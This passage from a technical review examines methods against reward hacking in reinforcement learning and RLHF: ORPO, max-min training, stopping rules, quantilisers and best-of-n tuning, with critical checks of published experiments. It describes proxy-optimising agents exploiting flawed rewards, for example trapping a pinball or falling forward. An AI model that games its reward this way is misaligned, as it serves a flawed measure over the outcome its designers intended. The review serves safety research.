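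This suggests that the penalty often rules out the best behaviour along with the hack, which is a serious practical concern. It does not contradict the no-fall guarantee, which does not cover the best policy. In the three-action problem, "always B" ranks below the reference policy at the formula's coefficient of 0.535, yet the optimum still improves the true reward. Passing the test does not ensure safety either. At a coefficient of 0.25, "always B" ranks above both the reference policy and "always C", but the optimum picks C 15% of the time and has a true reward of only 0.12.

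### Clipping, trimming and the uncomputed certificate

Chi-squared is used because it is sensitive to rare events, but this sensitivity also makes it hard to estimate. The penalty uses the exponential of the discriminator's output, so an error of 3 in the log-ratio changes the penalty by a factor of about 20. Laidlaw and colleagues found that training crashed with numerical errors unless they capped the penalty added to each reward.

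In traffic, glucose and the gridworld, the caps were at least thousands of times the proxy's standard deviation. In the pandemic simulator, the cap was 0.1, only 1.25 standard deviations. A cap that low can remove the protection. In the three-action problem, it would leave C with an adjusted reward of at least 2.3, more than B could have, so the policy would eventually always pick C.

Yet changing the caps hardly affected the results. The pandemic score for the state-only penalty went from −10.68 to −10.77 with a cap ten times smaller, and to −10.73 with one ten times larger. The smaller cap, 0.01, is below the typical size of the penalty at the coefficient used, so it must have cut off many penalties. The stable score makes the algorithm easier to tune, and suggests that the pandemic result did not depend on punishing rare states as severely as the theorem requires. Training the policy before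 the discriminator had a larger effect in that simulator, lowering the score to −11.51.

Laidlaw and colleagues discard the highest and lowest 1% of values before averaging, to make the estimate of the divergence more stable. Suppose the reference policy takes some action once in a million steps and the new policy takes it in 0.9% of steps. That action alone contributes about 81 to the chi-squared divergence, and the trimming discards all of it. The resulting underestimate is conservative during training, because the algorithm divides the penalty by $\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}$, so a smaller estimate makes the penalty larger. It would be dangerous in a check of the finished policy, because the bound would look better than it is.

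Such a check would be valuable because a positive bound proves that the true reward has risen, however imperfect the training was. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) says that optimising the bound can "provably increase the true reward, even without access to it". The paper is more careful and relies on experiments to show that improvement is possible in realistic environments.

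But the experiments report the true reward, not the value of the bound. For the policies that improved, it is therefore unclear whether the theorem would have certified the improvement or whether the bound was negative, as it is for "always B". Computing the bound would require a value of $r$ and an untrimmed estimate of the chi-squared divergence, which depends most on the states and actions with the least data.

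## Training against the worst plausible true reward

ORPO's bound is looser than necessary. In the three-action problem, it guarantees only about half of the tilted policy's actual gain. Liu and colleagues remove this slack with max-min optimisation, which searches for the policy with the highest worst-case return over all true rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy.

### The adversary's choice

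The calculation imagines an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the true reward that suits it least. It takes four steps:

1. Standardise the proxy to get $\tilde Z$, as in the proof of ORPO's bound, and standardise every candidate true reward too. This changes the units of the answer but not which policy is best.
2. Write each candidate as $R=r\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,W$, where $W$ has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with the proxy. The correlation fixes the first term, so the adversary can choose only $W$.
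3. Let $L=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ be the ratio of new to old frequency, and let $g$ be the new policy's mean standardised proxy reward. The part of the change in behaviour that the proxy does not explain is $L-1-g\tilde Z$, and its size under the reference policy is $\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$.
4. The most harmful $W$ points in exactly the opposite direction to this unexplained part.

The adversary's reward is therefore

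$$R^*=r\tilde Z-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{L-1-g\tilde Z}{\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}},$$

and the policy's return under it is

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

Liu and colleagues score each policy by its worst-case return, and training maximises this score. The score is also the gain in true reward over the reference policy that the method guarantees, because the reference policy scores zero under every candidate reward.

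Liu and colleagues derive the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. The candidates lie on a sphere, which is not a convex set, so the derivation also relies on the fact that a linear function on a sphere has no local minimum other than the global one.

ORPO penalises a policy for its whole distance from the reference, while the max-min objective penalises only the part that the proxy gain does not explain. Some candidate reward attains the max-min bound, so no higher bound follows from $r$ alone, and ORPO's bound cannot exceed it. The set of candidate rewards is also less extreme than those in much earlier work on robust reinforcement learning, which let the adversary lower the reward in every state independently. Here the reward's spread is limited, so lowering it in one place leaves the adversary less room to lower it elsewhere.

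### The three-action problem under max-min

| Policy | ORPO's bound | Max-min bound | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted policy | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| KL optimum at λ = 1 | −0.64 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Always B | −0.44 | −0.29 | 0.75 |
| Always C | −18.9 | −7.4 | −7.4 |

The max-min bound equals the actual gain in three of the four rows. With three actions, the set contains only two rewards, the actual one and one that values C at 7.67, and these three policies gain no more under the actual reward than under the other. For "always B", the bound comes from the other reward, under which avoiding C is a mistake.

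The exact max-min optimum picks B 94.3% of the time and C 5.7%. Its true reward is 0.657, slightly above the 0.647 of ORPO's optimum. Its larger advantage is that it is less sensitive to a wrong $r$. It is the same policy for every assumed $r$ from just above zero to 0.93, and beyond that it switches to always picking C. ORPO's optimum already does worse than the reference policy when the assumed $r$ is above about 0.8. The max-min optimum is unusually stable here because three actions leave only one direction that is uncorrelated with the proxy. In larger problems it would change more gradually with the assumed $r$.

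Assuming too low an $r$ is safe in theory. If a policy's bound is zero or more at some $r$, its proxy gain cannot be negative, so raising $r$ increases the first term of the bound and shrinks the second. A certificate calculated at $r=0.1$ therefore still holds if the true correlation is 0.5.

### Rewards built from known features

The set of all correlated rewards includes many that no designer would have in mind. Liu and colleagues' second method, linear max-min, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown, non-negative weights, so the adversary chooses only the weights. In traffic, the features are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars.

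The linearity assumption rules out nearly every possible true reward. With three features, fixing the mean, the spread and the correlation leaves at most a one-dimensional family of possible weights. The same policy can therefore look much safer under linear max-min.

Liu and colleagues get a formula for the worst weights by first "whitening" the features, which means mixing them into new ones that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They then require the weights on the whitened features to be non-negative. This differs from requiring non-negative weights on the original features, so the set of weights they optimise against may not be quite the set they describe.

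Whitening also makes the weights harder to interpret, because each whitened feature mixes several of the original ones. Liu and colleagues use the weights to diagnose which features a policy might exploit, but most of the weight vectors they report have length one, as weights on whitened features would. Their two analyses of the traffic task also conflict. During training, the weight on distance between cars shrinks almost to zero and acceleration dominates, but when they evaluate the finished policies, distance has the largest weight for most methods.

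### Five environments

Liu and colleagues used the same five environments as Laidlaw and colleagues, with five random seeds. They compared their max-min methods with ORPO and with a version of ORPO whose discriminator gets much more training. In traffic, the extra training cut the discriminator's loss in each round from about 1.4 to below 0.2, so it could now tell the two policies apart. The max-min methods use the same longer training schedule, which raised the running time from roughly 5 hours to 10 in traffic and from 7 hours to 37 in the insulin simulator.

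The language model experiment also used an ensemble. Its proxy was the average score of five 70-million-parameter reward models, fine-tuned from the same starting network with different seeds.

The true rewards were as follows, with glucose in thousands:

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
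| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
| ORPO, better discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 | – |
| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 | 16.32 |
| Linear max-min | −675 | −9.90 | – | – | – |
| Ensemble | – | – | – | – | 16.12 |

Max-min beat the reference policy in all five environments, while ORPO beat it in four. But ORPO had a higher true reward than max-min in traffic, the gridworld and the language-model task. The linear variant did best in the pandemic simulator and nearly matched ORPO in traffic.

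The ensemble improved the language model's score by 0.15, max-min by 0.35 and ORPO by 0.54. Liu and colleagues conclude that an ensemble alone is not enough, but their result covers only a plain average of five small models that share a starting network and probably many of their errors. Max-min's lead over the ensemble (0.20) is about the same as ORPO's lead over max-min (0.19).

If ORPO works because it penalises the occupancy divergence, the better discriminator should help, because it estimates that divergence more accurately. It did help in the pandemic simulator, and slightly in glucose. But the true reward fell from −666 to −799 in traffic and from 9.10 to 7.96 in the gridworld. ORPO did better in traffic with a discriminator that had learned almost nothing, so an accurate chi-squared penalty cannot explain that result.

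### Negative certificates and rising true rewards

Max-min has its clearest lead in worst-case return, measured in standard deviations of the candidate rewards:

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −19,600 | −5,310,000 | −27.5 | −1.51 | −1.84 |
| ORPO, better discriminator | −13,500 | −4,460,000 | −8.8 | −1.09 | – |
| Max-min | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −1.37 | −0.10 |
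| Linear max-min | −11,900 | −682,000 | – | – | – |

Every number in the table is negative, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement for any of these policies, even though nearly all of them raised the true reward.

In the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments, max-min training began from a copy of the reference policy, so it started at about zero on its own objective. It finished at −268, −63 and −1.7 respectively. A perfect optimiser would not have returned policies that scored worse than the starting point, so the rise in true reward did not come from successfully finding the policy with the best worst case.

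That search is difficult because the objective falls steeply in most directions from the reference policy and rises in only a few narrow ones. At $r=0.3$, a step improves the worst case only if the change in behaviour that the proxy doesn't explain is less than about a third of the proxy gain, with both measured in standard deviations. An ordinary update to a neural network changes many things unrelated to the proxy, so most steps lower the objective.

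Liu and colleagues prove a convergence theorem that bounds the average size of the gradient by terms that shrink with more updates, larger batches and, more slowly, more samples for estimating occupancy ratios. Halving the last term takes sixteen times as many samples. The theorem assumes that the objective is smooth, but the smoothness constant grows without limit as the policy approaches the reference, which is where training starts in three of the environments. It also assumes that the occupancy ratios are bounded, but in traffic the discriminator's output was infinite for some states and actions. Even if these assumptions held, the theorem would guarantee only a point where the gradient is small, which may not be the best policy.

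The size of the worst-case returns should also be treated with caution, because the chi-squared estimate depends on exponentials and a few extreme discriminator outputs can dominate it. In an average over 4,000 steps, a single output of 40 could produce ORPO's worst-case return of −5.3 million in the pandemic simulator. Liu and colleagues also leave out states and actions that the reference policy never visits. In traffic, ORPO spent about 0.04% of its time in these states and actions, while max-min spent none.

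The traffic figures also vary with $r$ far more than the formula predicts, which casts doubt on them. For a fixed policy, $g$ and $\chi^2$ do not depend on the $r$ used in the evaluation, so once the second term dominates, moving from $r=0.1$ to $r=0.9$ should shrink the worst case by a factor of about 2.3. Liu and colleagues report −2,795 and −22 for the same max-min policy, a factor of 127. The estimated ratios may be the cause, since the formula fits their gridworld scores well, and there they could count visits instead of relying on a discriminator. Whatever the cause, the gap between −268 and −19,600 does not mean that one policy is 73 times safer.

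In the gridworld, the max-min policy scored −1.66 at an evaluation $r$ of 0.1 and −0.05 at 0.9. Its bound would turn positive at an $r$ of roughly 0.91, so the proxy would have to be about that strong for a certificate.

Linear max-min is the exception. It certifies gains of 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy's features. That assumption is false in both environments, because the traffic proxy omits commute time and the pandemic proxy omits political cost. When Liu and colleagues repeated the calculation with the true reward's features, the certified gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

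Both methods do better on a less demanding test. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of feature weights for each of several values of $r$ and averaged each policy's reward over them. Max-min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of $r$ in traffic and the pandemic simulator, and the reference policy had the lowest average throughout. This is reasonable evidence that the trained policies improve on the reference for most rewards of this form. However, these averages don't show how the policies perform under the rare true reward that a worst-case guarantee is meant to cover.

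### When more caution makes the policy worse

A smaller $r$ should make training more cautious. Dividing the objective by $r$ gives the proxy gain minus a penalty with coefficient $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, which is 9.95 at $r=0.1$ and 0.48 at $r=0.9$. With a very small $r$, an exact optimiser would make only changes that follow the proxy closely, and would keep the reference policy if there were none.

The true rewards from the max-min runs do not follow this pattern:

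| Assumed r | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.48 | −169.3 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | −1,313 | −16.31 | −150.2 | 7.79 |
| 0.3 | −750 | −19.27 | −118.3 | 7.68 |
| 0.4 | −733 | −19.21 | −113.5 | 8.24 |
| 0.5 | −1,034 | −13.75 | −125.1 | 7.38 |
| 0.6 | −1,323 | −13.15 | −95.9 | 6.65 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.01 | −51.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | −1,359 | −11.20 | −33.3 | 1.02 |
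| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.05 | −48.2 | 0.37 |
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |

In 23 of the 36 settings, the policy ended below the reference. At $r=0.1$, this happened in all four environments. In the glucose environment, the policy lost more true reward at the most cautious setting than it gained at the best one.

The theory can explain failures at high $r$, where the penalty may be too weak for the real correlation, but not failures at low $r$, unless the real correlation is lower still. The most likely cause of the failures at low $r$ is that the policy learns mostly from the discriminator's errors when the penalty is nearly ten times as heavy as the proxy gain. The same problem probably spoiled ORPO's glucose runs at large coefficients. In the gridworld, training also starts from a random policy instead of a copy of the reference, so it has to find the narrow peak from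 far away. The gridworld scores near zero are even lower than the 2.35 that Laidlaw and colleagues got with no penalty, which suggests that the agent never learned to water the plants properly.

No single value of $r$ worked in every environment. Traffic needed 0.3 or 0.4, while pandemic and glucose needed at least 0.7. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate $r$, based on tests in traffic and the gridworld. In pandemic and glucose, a moderate $r$ would have produced policies well below the reference.

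### Choosing r without the true reward

Liu and colleagues tried nine values of $r$ in each environment and say they kept the run with the highest worst-case return. This procedure never uses the true reward, which is a practical advantage over how Laidlaw and colleagues tuned ORPO.

Worst-case return tracked true reward better than the failed certificates would suggest. Across the nine max-min runs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.87 in traffic, 0.85 in the pandemic simulator and 0.97 in glucose, but only 0.45 in the gridworld. In all four environments, the run with the highest worst-case return beat the reference policy. Worst-case return therefore seems useful for rejecting bad runs, even when it is far too low to certify a good one. However, four environments are a small sample, and the returns are not strictly comparable because each depends on its run's own $r$.

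Liu and colleagues did not follow their stated rule when they chose which gridworld run to report. The run at $r=0.2$ had the highest worst-case return, −0.72, and a true reward of 7.79, but they reported the run at $r=0.4$, which had a worst-case return of −1.37 and the highest true reward of the nine runs, 8.24. That run also spent the least time in states and actions the reference policy never visits, which may be why they chose it. The choice makes little difference to the comparison with the reference policy.

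A designer could also estimate $r$ from a sample of actions with known true rewards. Liu and colleagues suggest calculating a confidence interval for the correlation with Fisher's z-transformation, a standard method, and training with the lower end. The interval does not solve the problem of rare errors. If a sample of 100 actions from the three-action problem contains no C, the estimate is 1 and the interval has no width. One C gives an estimate close to the real value of 0.27, but two Cs, which occur in about 18% of such samples, make the estimate slightly negative.

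Their last suggestion, which they leave for future work, is to choose the policy that minimises the largest regret over all values of $r$. Regret here is how far the policy falls short of the best worst-case return achievable at that $r$.

### The ORPO re-run beside the original

The same study includes a partial replication of ORPO. The table compares it with Laidlaw and colleagues' results for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions. Each cell lists the original figure first and the re-run second. Glucose figures are in thousands.

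| Environment | Reference policy | Tuned ORPO | ORPO with a coefficient of about one proxy standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 / −1,004 | −1,150 / −666 | −1,850 / −1,064 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 / −12.01 | −11.17 / −12.84 | −12.20 / −12.22 |
| Glucose | −72.6 / −79.7 | −47.6 / −49.7 | −113.3 / −90.2 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 / 5.96 | 9.17 / 9.10 | 7.99 / 0.46 |

The glucose results replicate well, including the harm from a large coefficient. The language-model gain also replicates well, at 0.54 in the re-run and 0.57 in the original. In traffic, the two studies' reference scores differ by more than a factor of two, although Liu and colleagues say they used the reference policies from the original code repository. Different simulation lengths could explain the gap, so only comparisons within each study mean much.

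In the pandemic experiments, the two studies agree almost exactly at a coefficient of one standard deviation, where the policy barely moves from the reference. Their tuned results differ, and the re-run scored below the reference policy. A plausible explanation is that the true reward collapsed at half the best coefficient in the original sweep. If Liu and colleagues used the recommended value, they were close to that drop, where a small difference in training could have changed the result.

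The gridworld results are harder to explain. All nine of the re-run's scores below 1 came from coefficients between 0.021 and 0.050, where Laidlaw and colleagues report scores of about 8 to 9. Yet the re-run's tuned ORPO policy scored 9.10, so the code evidently can work in this environment.

The published settings do not explain the gap. Liu and colleagues used the official implementation, the same discount factor and the same proxy standard deviation of 0.05. They comment only that the coefficients cover a narrow range and that ORPO would need a wider search. The narrow range could explain why the nine scores are similar, but not why they are all so low. Four of the nine max-min runs in the gridworld collapsed to similarly low scores, so an optimisation failure shared by both methods seems more likely than a fault specific to ORPO's objective.

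In traffic, lowering ORPO's coefficient by 4%, from 0.000191 to 0.000183, changed the true reward from −689 to −1,109, yet the reported standard deviations are between 1 and 2. Retraining with different seeds should produce far more variation than that. Liu and colleagues describe five seeds, but their table of training settings lists a single seed, 0. The error bars may therefore reflect repeated evaluations of one trained policy. If so, small differences between methods in this study are weak evidence that one method is better.

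### Minimising regret and other robust objectives

A worst-case objective can reject a good policy because some candidate reward gives every policy a low score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tries to avoid this by using regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best policy's score under the same candidate reward. A reward that scores every policy low then causes little regret. The candidates are distributions of rewards close to the learned one, where closeness depends on how far each answer's score has to move. If the policy is flexible enough, the problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt.

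The paper's theory and experiments both find that the method is less pessimistic than ordinary worst-case training and limits over-optimisation better than existing baselines. But less pessimism is an advantage only if the set of candidate rewards is well chosen. Under one of the two candidates in the three-action problem, a policy that avoids C misses a large reward. The policy that minimises the maximum regret over both candidates therefore picks C 55% of the time, and its true reward is −2.3, compared with 0.657 for the max-min policy.

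The Wasserstein method uses a different set, centred on the learned reward, so it would not necessarily make this mistake. But the proxy overrates C by 8 points, so a set that limits score changes to less than 8 points would exclude the true reward, and no guarantee over that set would apply.

Robust training can also target errors that come from limited data. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study training on a fixed set of preference comparisons, where chance can make a poor answer look good or a decent one look bad. They prove that many existing methods are vulnerable to both errors, and their own method combines robust rewards with preference labels that change during training. This helps more with a reward learned from too few comparisons than with a hand-written proxy such as average speed, which stays wrong however much data the designers collect.

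## Stopping early and sampling from the top fraction

ORPO and max-min training change the objective, and in several experiments PPO could not optimise the new objective accurately. A simpler approach is to keep the proxy and limit how hard the agent optimises it. A designer can stop training before the true reward falls, or have the agent choose at random among the reference policy's better actions.

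### Why the true reward turns

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, an occupancy measure is a list of numbers, so each policy is a point in space. These points fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners are policies that never randomise. For the three-action problem, the polytope is a triangle with corners at "always A", "always B" and "always C". The return is a weighted sum of the occupancy shares, so a reward function is a direction in the same space, the one in which the return grows fastest.

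Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to explain over-optimisation. Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. From a point inside the polytope, it first moves straight along the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero. Training then has to follow the face, and if the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

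The path turns again at each new face. The proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, so later stretches point further from the proxy's direction and are more likely to lower the true reward. When the angle between the two rewards is small, only a sharp turn can lower the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle after removing any part of a reward that affects all policies equally, such as a constant bonus. In the three-action problem, the angle between the proxy and true rewards is 152°, even though their correlation is 0.27. The angle counts every action equally, while the correlation gives C a weight of only 1%. The steepest path from the reference policy therefore lowers the true reward immediately, whereas the KL optimum briefly raised it by changing rare actions slowly at first.

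### The stopping rule

Suppose a designer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues prove that training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1},\tilde R)-J(\pi_i,\tilde R)}{\|\mu_{\pi_{i+1}}-\mu_{\pi_i}\|}<\sin\theta\,\|M\tilde R\|.$$

Here $M\tilde R$ is the proxy without the part that affects all policies equally, and the double bars denote ordinary straight-line length. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of movement, which cannot exceed $\|M\tilde R\|$. With $\theta=30°$, training stops when a step yields less than half of that maximum. Such a step points more than 60° away from the proxy, so some reward within 30° of the proxy lies more than 90° from the step and would fall. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality reversed, and would continue exactly when the theorem requires a stop.)

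Until the rule stops training, no step lowers any candidate true reward, so the final policy cannot be worse than the starting one. If the proxy gain per unit of movement never increases during training, the stopping point also has the best worst-case return on the training path. If that gain sometimes increases, the rule may stop too early, but it still prevents the true reward from falling.

A wrong $\theta$ removes this protection. In the three-action problem, the steepest path from the reference policy reaches the edge of the triangle at a policy that picks B 37% of the time and C 63%. It then follows the edge to "always C", and a step along the edge yields 65% of the maximum gain. If the assumed angle is below 41°, the rule lets training continue to "always C". If it is between 41° and 90°, training stops on reaching the edge, where the true reward is already −2.8. The real angle is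 152°, which is outside the range where the formula works because the sine falls again after 90°, and the only safe choice at such a large angle is not to start training.

The same set of candidate rewards also leads to a worst-case objective that does not depend on a training path. It is the proxy return minus

$$\tan\theta\,\|M\tilde R\|\,\|\mu_\pi\|\sin\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the occupancy measure and the proxy. As in max-min training, the penalty applies only to the part of the behaviour that does not point along the proxy, but it uses straight-line distance and no reference policy. Any local maximum is also a global one. Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule but not this objective.

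They also give an upper limit on how much true reward stopping early can lose. If both rewards have length one, the shortfall from the best policy is at most the polytope's diameter minus $\cos\theta$ times the distance travelled. No path can end further from its start than the diameter, so this limit is at least 13% of the diameter for $\theta=30°$ and 50% for $\theta=60°$. The proof also assumes that every unit of movement gains as much as a unit of movement straight along the proxy, which is true only before the first turn.

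### The test on small decision problems

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in gridworlds of up to 14 by 14 cells, cliff worlds where the agent has a 50% chance of slipping off an edge, tree-shaped problems, and random problems with up to 512 states. In each environment they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They used value iteration, an exact planning method, to find the best policies at 27 levels of optimisation pressure. This gave 30,400 data points, including the 19.3% in which the true reward rose and then fell.

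The stopping rule prevented every fall, though 320 results are missing because of numerical errors. It also cost a lot of true reward:

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff world | 44% | 44% | 14% |
| Gridworld with a safe path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Gridworld | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Random problem | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |

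These figures are for training with an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour. A second way of varying the pressure gave almost the same losses.

The average loss is high partly because four runs in five had no fall in true reward to prevent. But even among the runs with a fall, a fitted line shows an average loss of 39% when the fall was tiny, and no net benefit until the fall reached about 21% of the true reward's full range. The line fits loosely, explaining only 23% of the variation.

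The stopping rule's success follows from its theorem, unlike the gains from ORPO and max-min training. The environments were small enough to compute occupancy measures directly, and the experimenters knew the exact angle between the two rewards because they had sampled both. The experiment therefore confirms that the rule works when its conditions hold, but not that a designer can meet them.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle $\theta$ from expert judgements or from the amount of data behind a learned reward. An estimate that is too high is safe but stops training sooner than necessary. To recover some of the lost reward, they propose obtaining a more accurate proxy, with a smaller $\theta$, whenever the rule would stop training, and then continuing. They prove that this reaches the best policy for the true reward if $\theta$ shrinks to zero, but they report no experiment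 with it.

Occupancy measures are hard to compute for larger problems. The number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states, and estimates from sampled behaviour are noisy. Even the small problems took about 100 hours on a 64-core machine and another 100 on an 8-core one. Karwowski and colleagues did not test the rule on neural networks.

For language models, *EvalStop* (2026) proposes a rule that needs no angle. It stops an RLHF run when scores on separate evaluation tasks indicate over-optimisation. In a simulated training platform with healthy and over-optimised runs, 98% of its alarms were correct, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy runs. It cut wasted computation by 22% on workloads with many RLHF runs. A detector that waited for the training loss to level off found half as many over-optimised runs. *EvalStop* has no test on real training runs, so these results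 depend on how realistic the simulated scores are. The rule also has no guarantee like that of Karwowski and colleagues.

### Quantilisation

A quantiliser limits optimisation without a training path. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It takes three steps:

1. Rank the reference policy's actions by proxy reward.
2. Keep the best ones until their reference probabilities add up to a chosen fraction $q$.
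3. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to its reference probability.

A quantiliser that samples from the top fraction $q$ of actions makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The expected harm that the proxy leaves out can therefore grow by at most the same factor, as long as the harm is never negative. The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), sampling from the top 10% causes at most ten times as much expected harm as the reference policy, and sampling from the top 1% causes at most a hundred times as much.

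Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar limit, because choosing among $n$ samples can make an action at most $n$ times as likely. The table compares the mean true reward of the two methods in the three-action problem at equal limits:

| Largest possible increase in probability | Quantiliser ($q=1/n$) | Best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
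| 100 | −5 | −2.8 |

At $q=0.5$ the quantiliser picks B 98% of the time and C 2%. Its true reward is 0.88, compared with at best 0.46 for the KL penalty, 0.647 for ORPO's objective and 0.657 for max-min training. It does better because it uses only the ranking of the actions, so C's proxy score of 3 has the same effect as a score of 1.1 would. But if $q$ is below about 0.11, it does worse than the reference policy, and at $q=0.01$ it always picks C.

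If the proxy never underrates an action, the quantiliser's mean true reward is at least its mean proxy reward minus $k/q$, where $k$ is the average amount by which the proxy overrates the reference policy's actions. Here $k=0.08$, so at $q=0.5$ the bound is $1.04-0.16=0.88$, which equals the quantiliser's actual mean true reward. Neither ORPO's bound nor the max-min bound certifies this policy, because both also allow for a true reward under which C is excellent. Under that reward, the quantiliser would earn about 0.38, less than the reference policy. The quantiliser's guarantee is stronger because it relies on a stronger assumption about the direction of the proxy's errors.

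Choosing $q$ requires an estimate of $k$. If the designer believes that $k$ is below 0.02, the bound is highest at $q=0.01$, where the policy always picks C. As with $r$, a small sample of reference actions may miss C, and the estimate would then be zero.

Long sequences of decisions cause another difficulty. If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each decision, quantilising each one separately keeps the limit at $1/q$. But if harm depends on a particular combination of ten decisions, quantilising each at $q=0.5$ can make that combination 1,024 times as likely. Quantilising whole plans avoids this, but the agent then has to compare plans instead of single actions. MIRI lists repeated games as a weakness of ordinary quantilisers, along with situations where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. In those situations, the reference policy's large benefits may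 balance its large harms, and a quantiliser could multiply the harms without multiplying the benefits.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adapts the idea to an agent that observes false rewards in some states, called corrupt states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then moves to a random state among those with high observed rewards and stays there. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the threshold for a high reward is $1-\sqrt\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the share of states that are corrupt. With one corrupt state in 10,000, the threshold is 0.99. If 1% of all states reach it, at most one in a hundred of those is corrupt. The average regret approaches zero as corrupt states become rarer. However, the agent has to visit the corrupt states while exploring, which is unsafe where a single visit does lasting damage.

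### Quantilisers trained on human demonstrations

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisation in three simulated tasks. People supplied demonstrations of each task, and a neural network learned to imitate the ones with the highest proxy reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the proxy optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
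| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between bumpers |

The quantilisers beat the reinforcement learning agent that optimised the proxy in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantiliser with $q=0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but those with larger $q$ barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation.

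These results do not match the theory. Carey extends Taylor's bound to proxies that can underrate behaviour by up to a fixed amount, and shows that quantilising then gives the best possible guarantee. When the proxy can underrate behaviour without limit, only imitation has a guarantee. Only Video Pinball meets the condition for quantilising, because its hidden penalty can only lower the true score, yet quantilising worked best in Hopper, where it has no guarantee.

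One likely reason is the small amount of training data. The top 1% is only about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. The theorem also assumes exact sampling from the top fraction, whereas a network that imitates it imperfectly can take actions that no demonstrator took. The experiment shows that imitating good demonstrations is safer than optimising a bad proxy, but with five seeds per quantiliser, it gives only weak evidence that selecting the top fraction adds anything.

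### Choosing how many answers to sample

Best-of-$n$ is easier to apply to language models, but its gold score can also peak and then fall, as Gao and colleagues' curves show. In the three-action problem, the true reward peaks at four samples and is below the reference policy's by ten.

Khalaf and colleagues propose to find the peak in advance. Their method, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores and replaces each proxy score with its percentile $u$ among the reference policy's answers. If $R(u)$ is the true reward at percentile $u$, the best $n$ satisfies

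$$\int_0^1 R(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The left side is the slope of the mean true reward as $n$ grows, so it is zero at the peak. HedgeTune solves the equation numerically and rounds $n$ to a whole number.

The method also works for two variants of best-of-$n$. Soft best-of-$n$ chooses among the $n$ answers with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda\times\text{proxy}}$, so a larger $\lambda$ favours high scores more. The mean true reward peaks when true reward and proxy percentile are no longer correlated among the selected answers. Best-of-Poisson draws the number of samples at random and keeps the best answer. Khalaf and colleagues show that its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same mean proxy reward. A developer can therefore use it to approximate the KL optimum at different strengths without retraining, though that optimum is for proxy percentiles,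 not the original scores.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the mean true reward has at most one peak or trough as the number of samples $n$ grows. Khalaf and colleagues state it for every bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition. Suppose answers in the bottom half by proxy score are worth 0, those from there to the 99th percentile are worth 1, and those above it are tricks worth 0, except the top 0.01%, which are good answers worth 1. The mean true reward then rises from 0.49 with one sample to 0.93 with six, falls to 0.06 with 500, and approaches 1 with 100,000. The theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises. Otherwise, HedgeTune may choose the wrong turning point.

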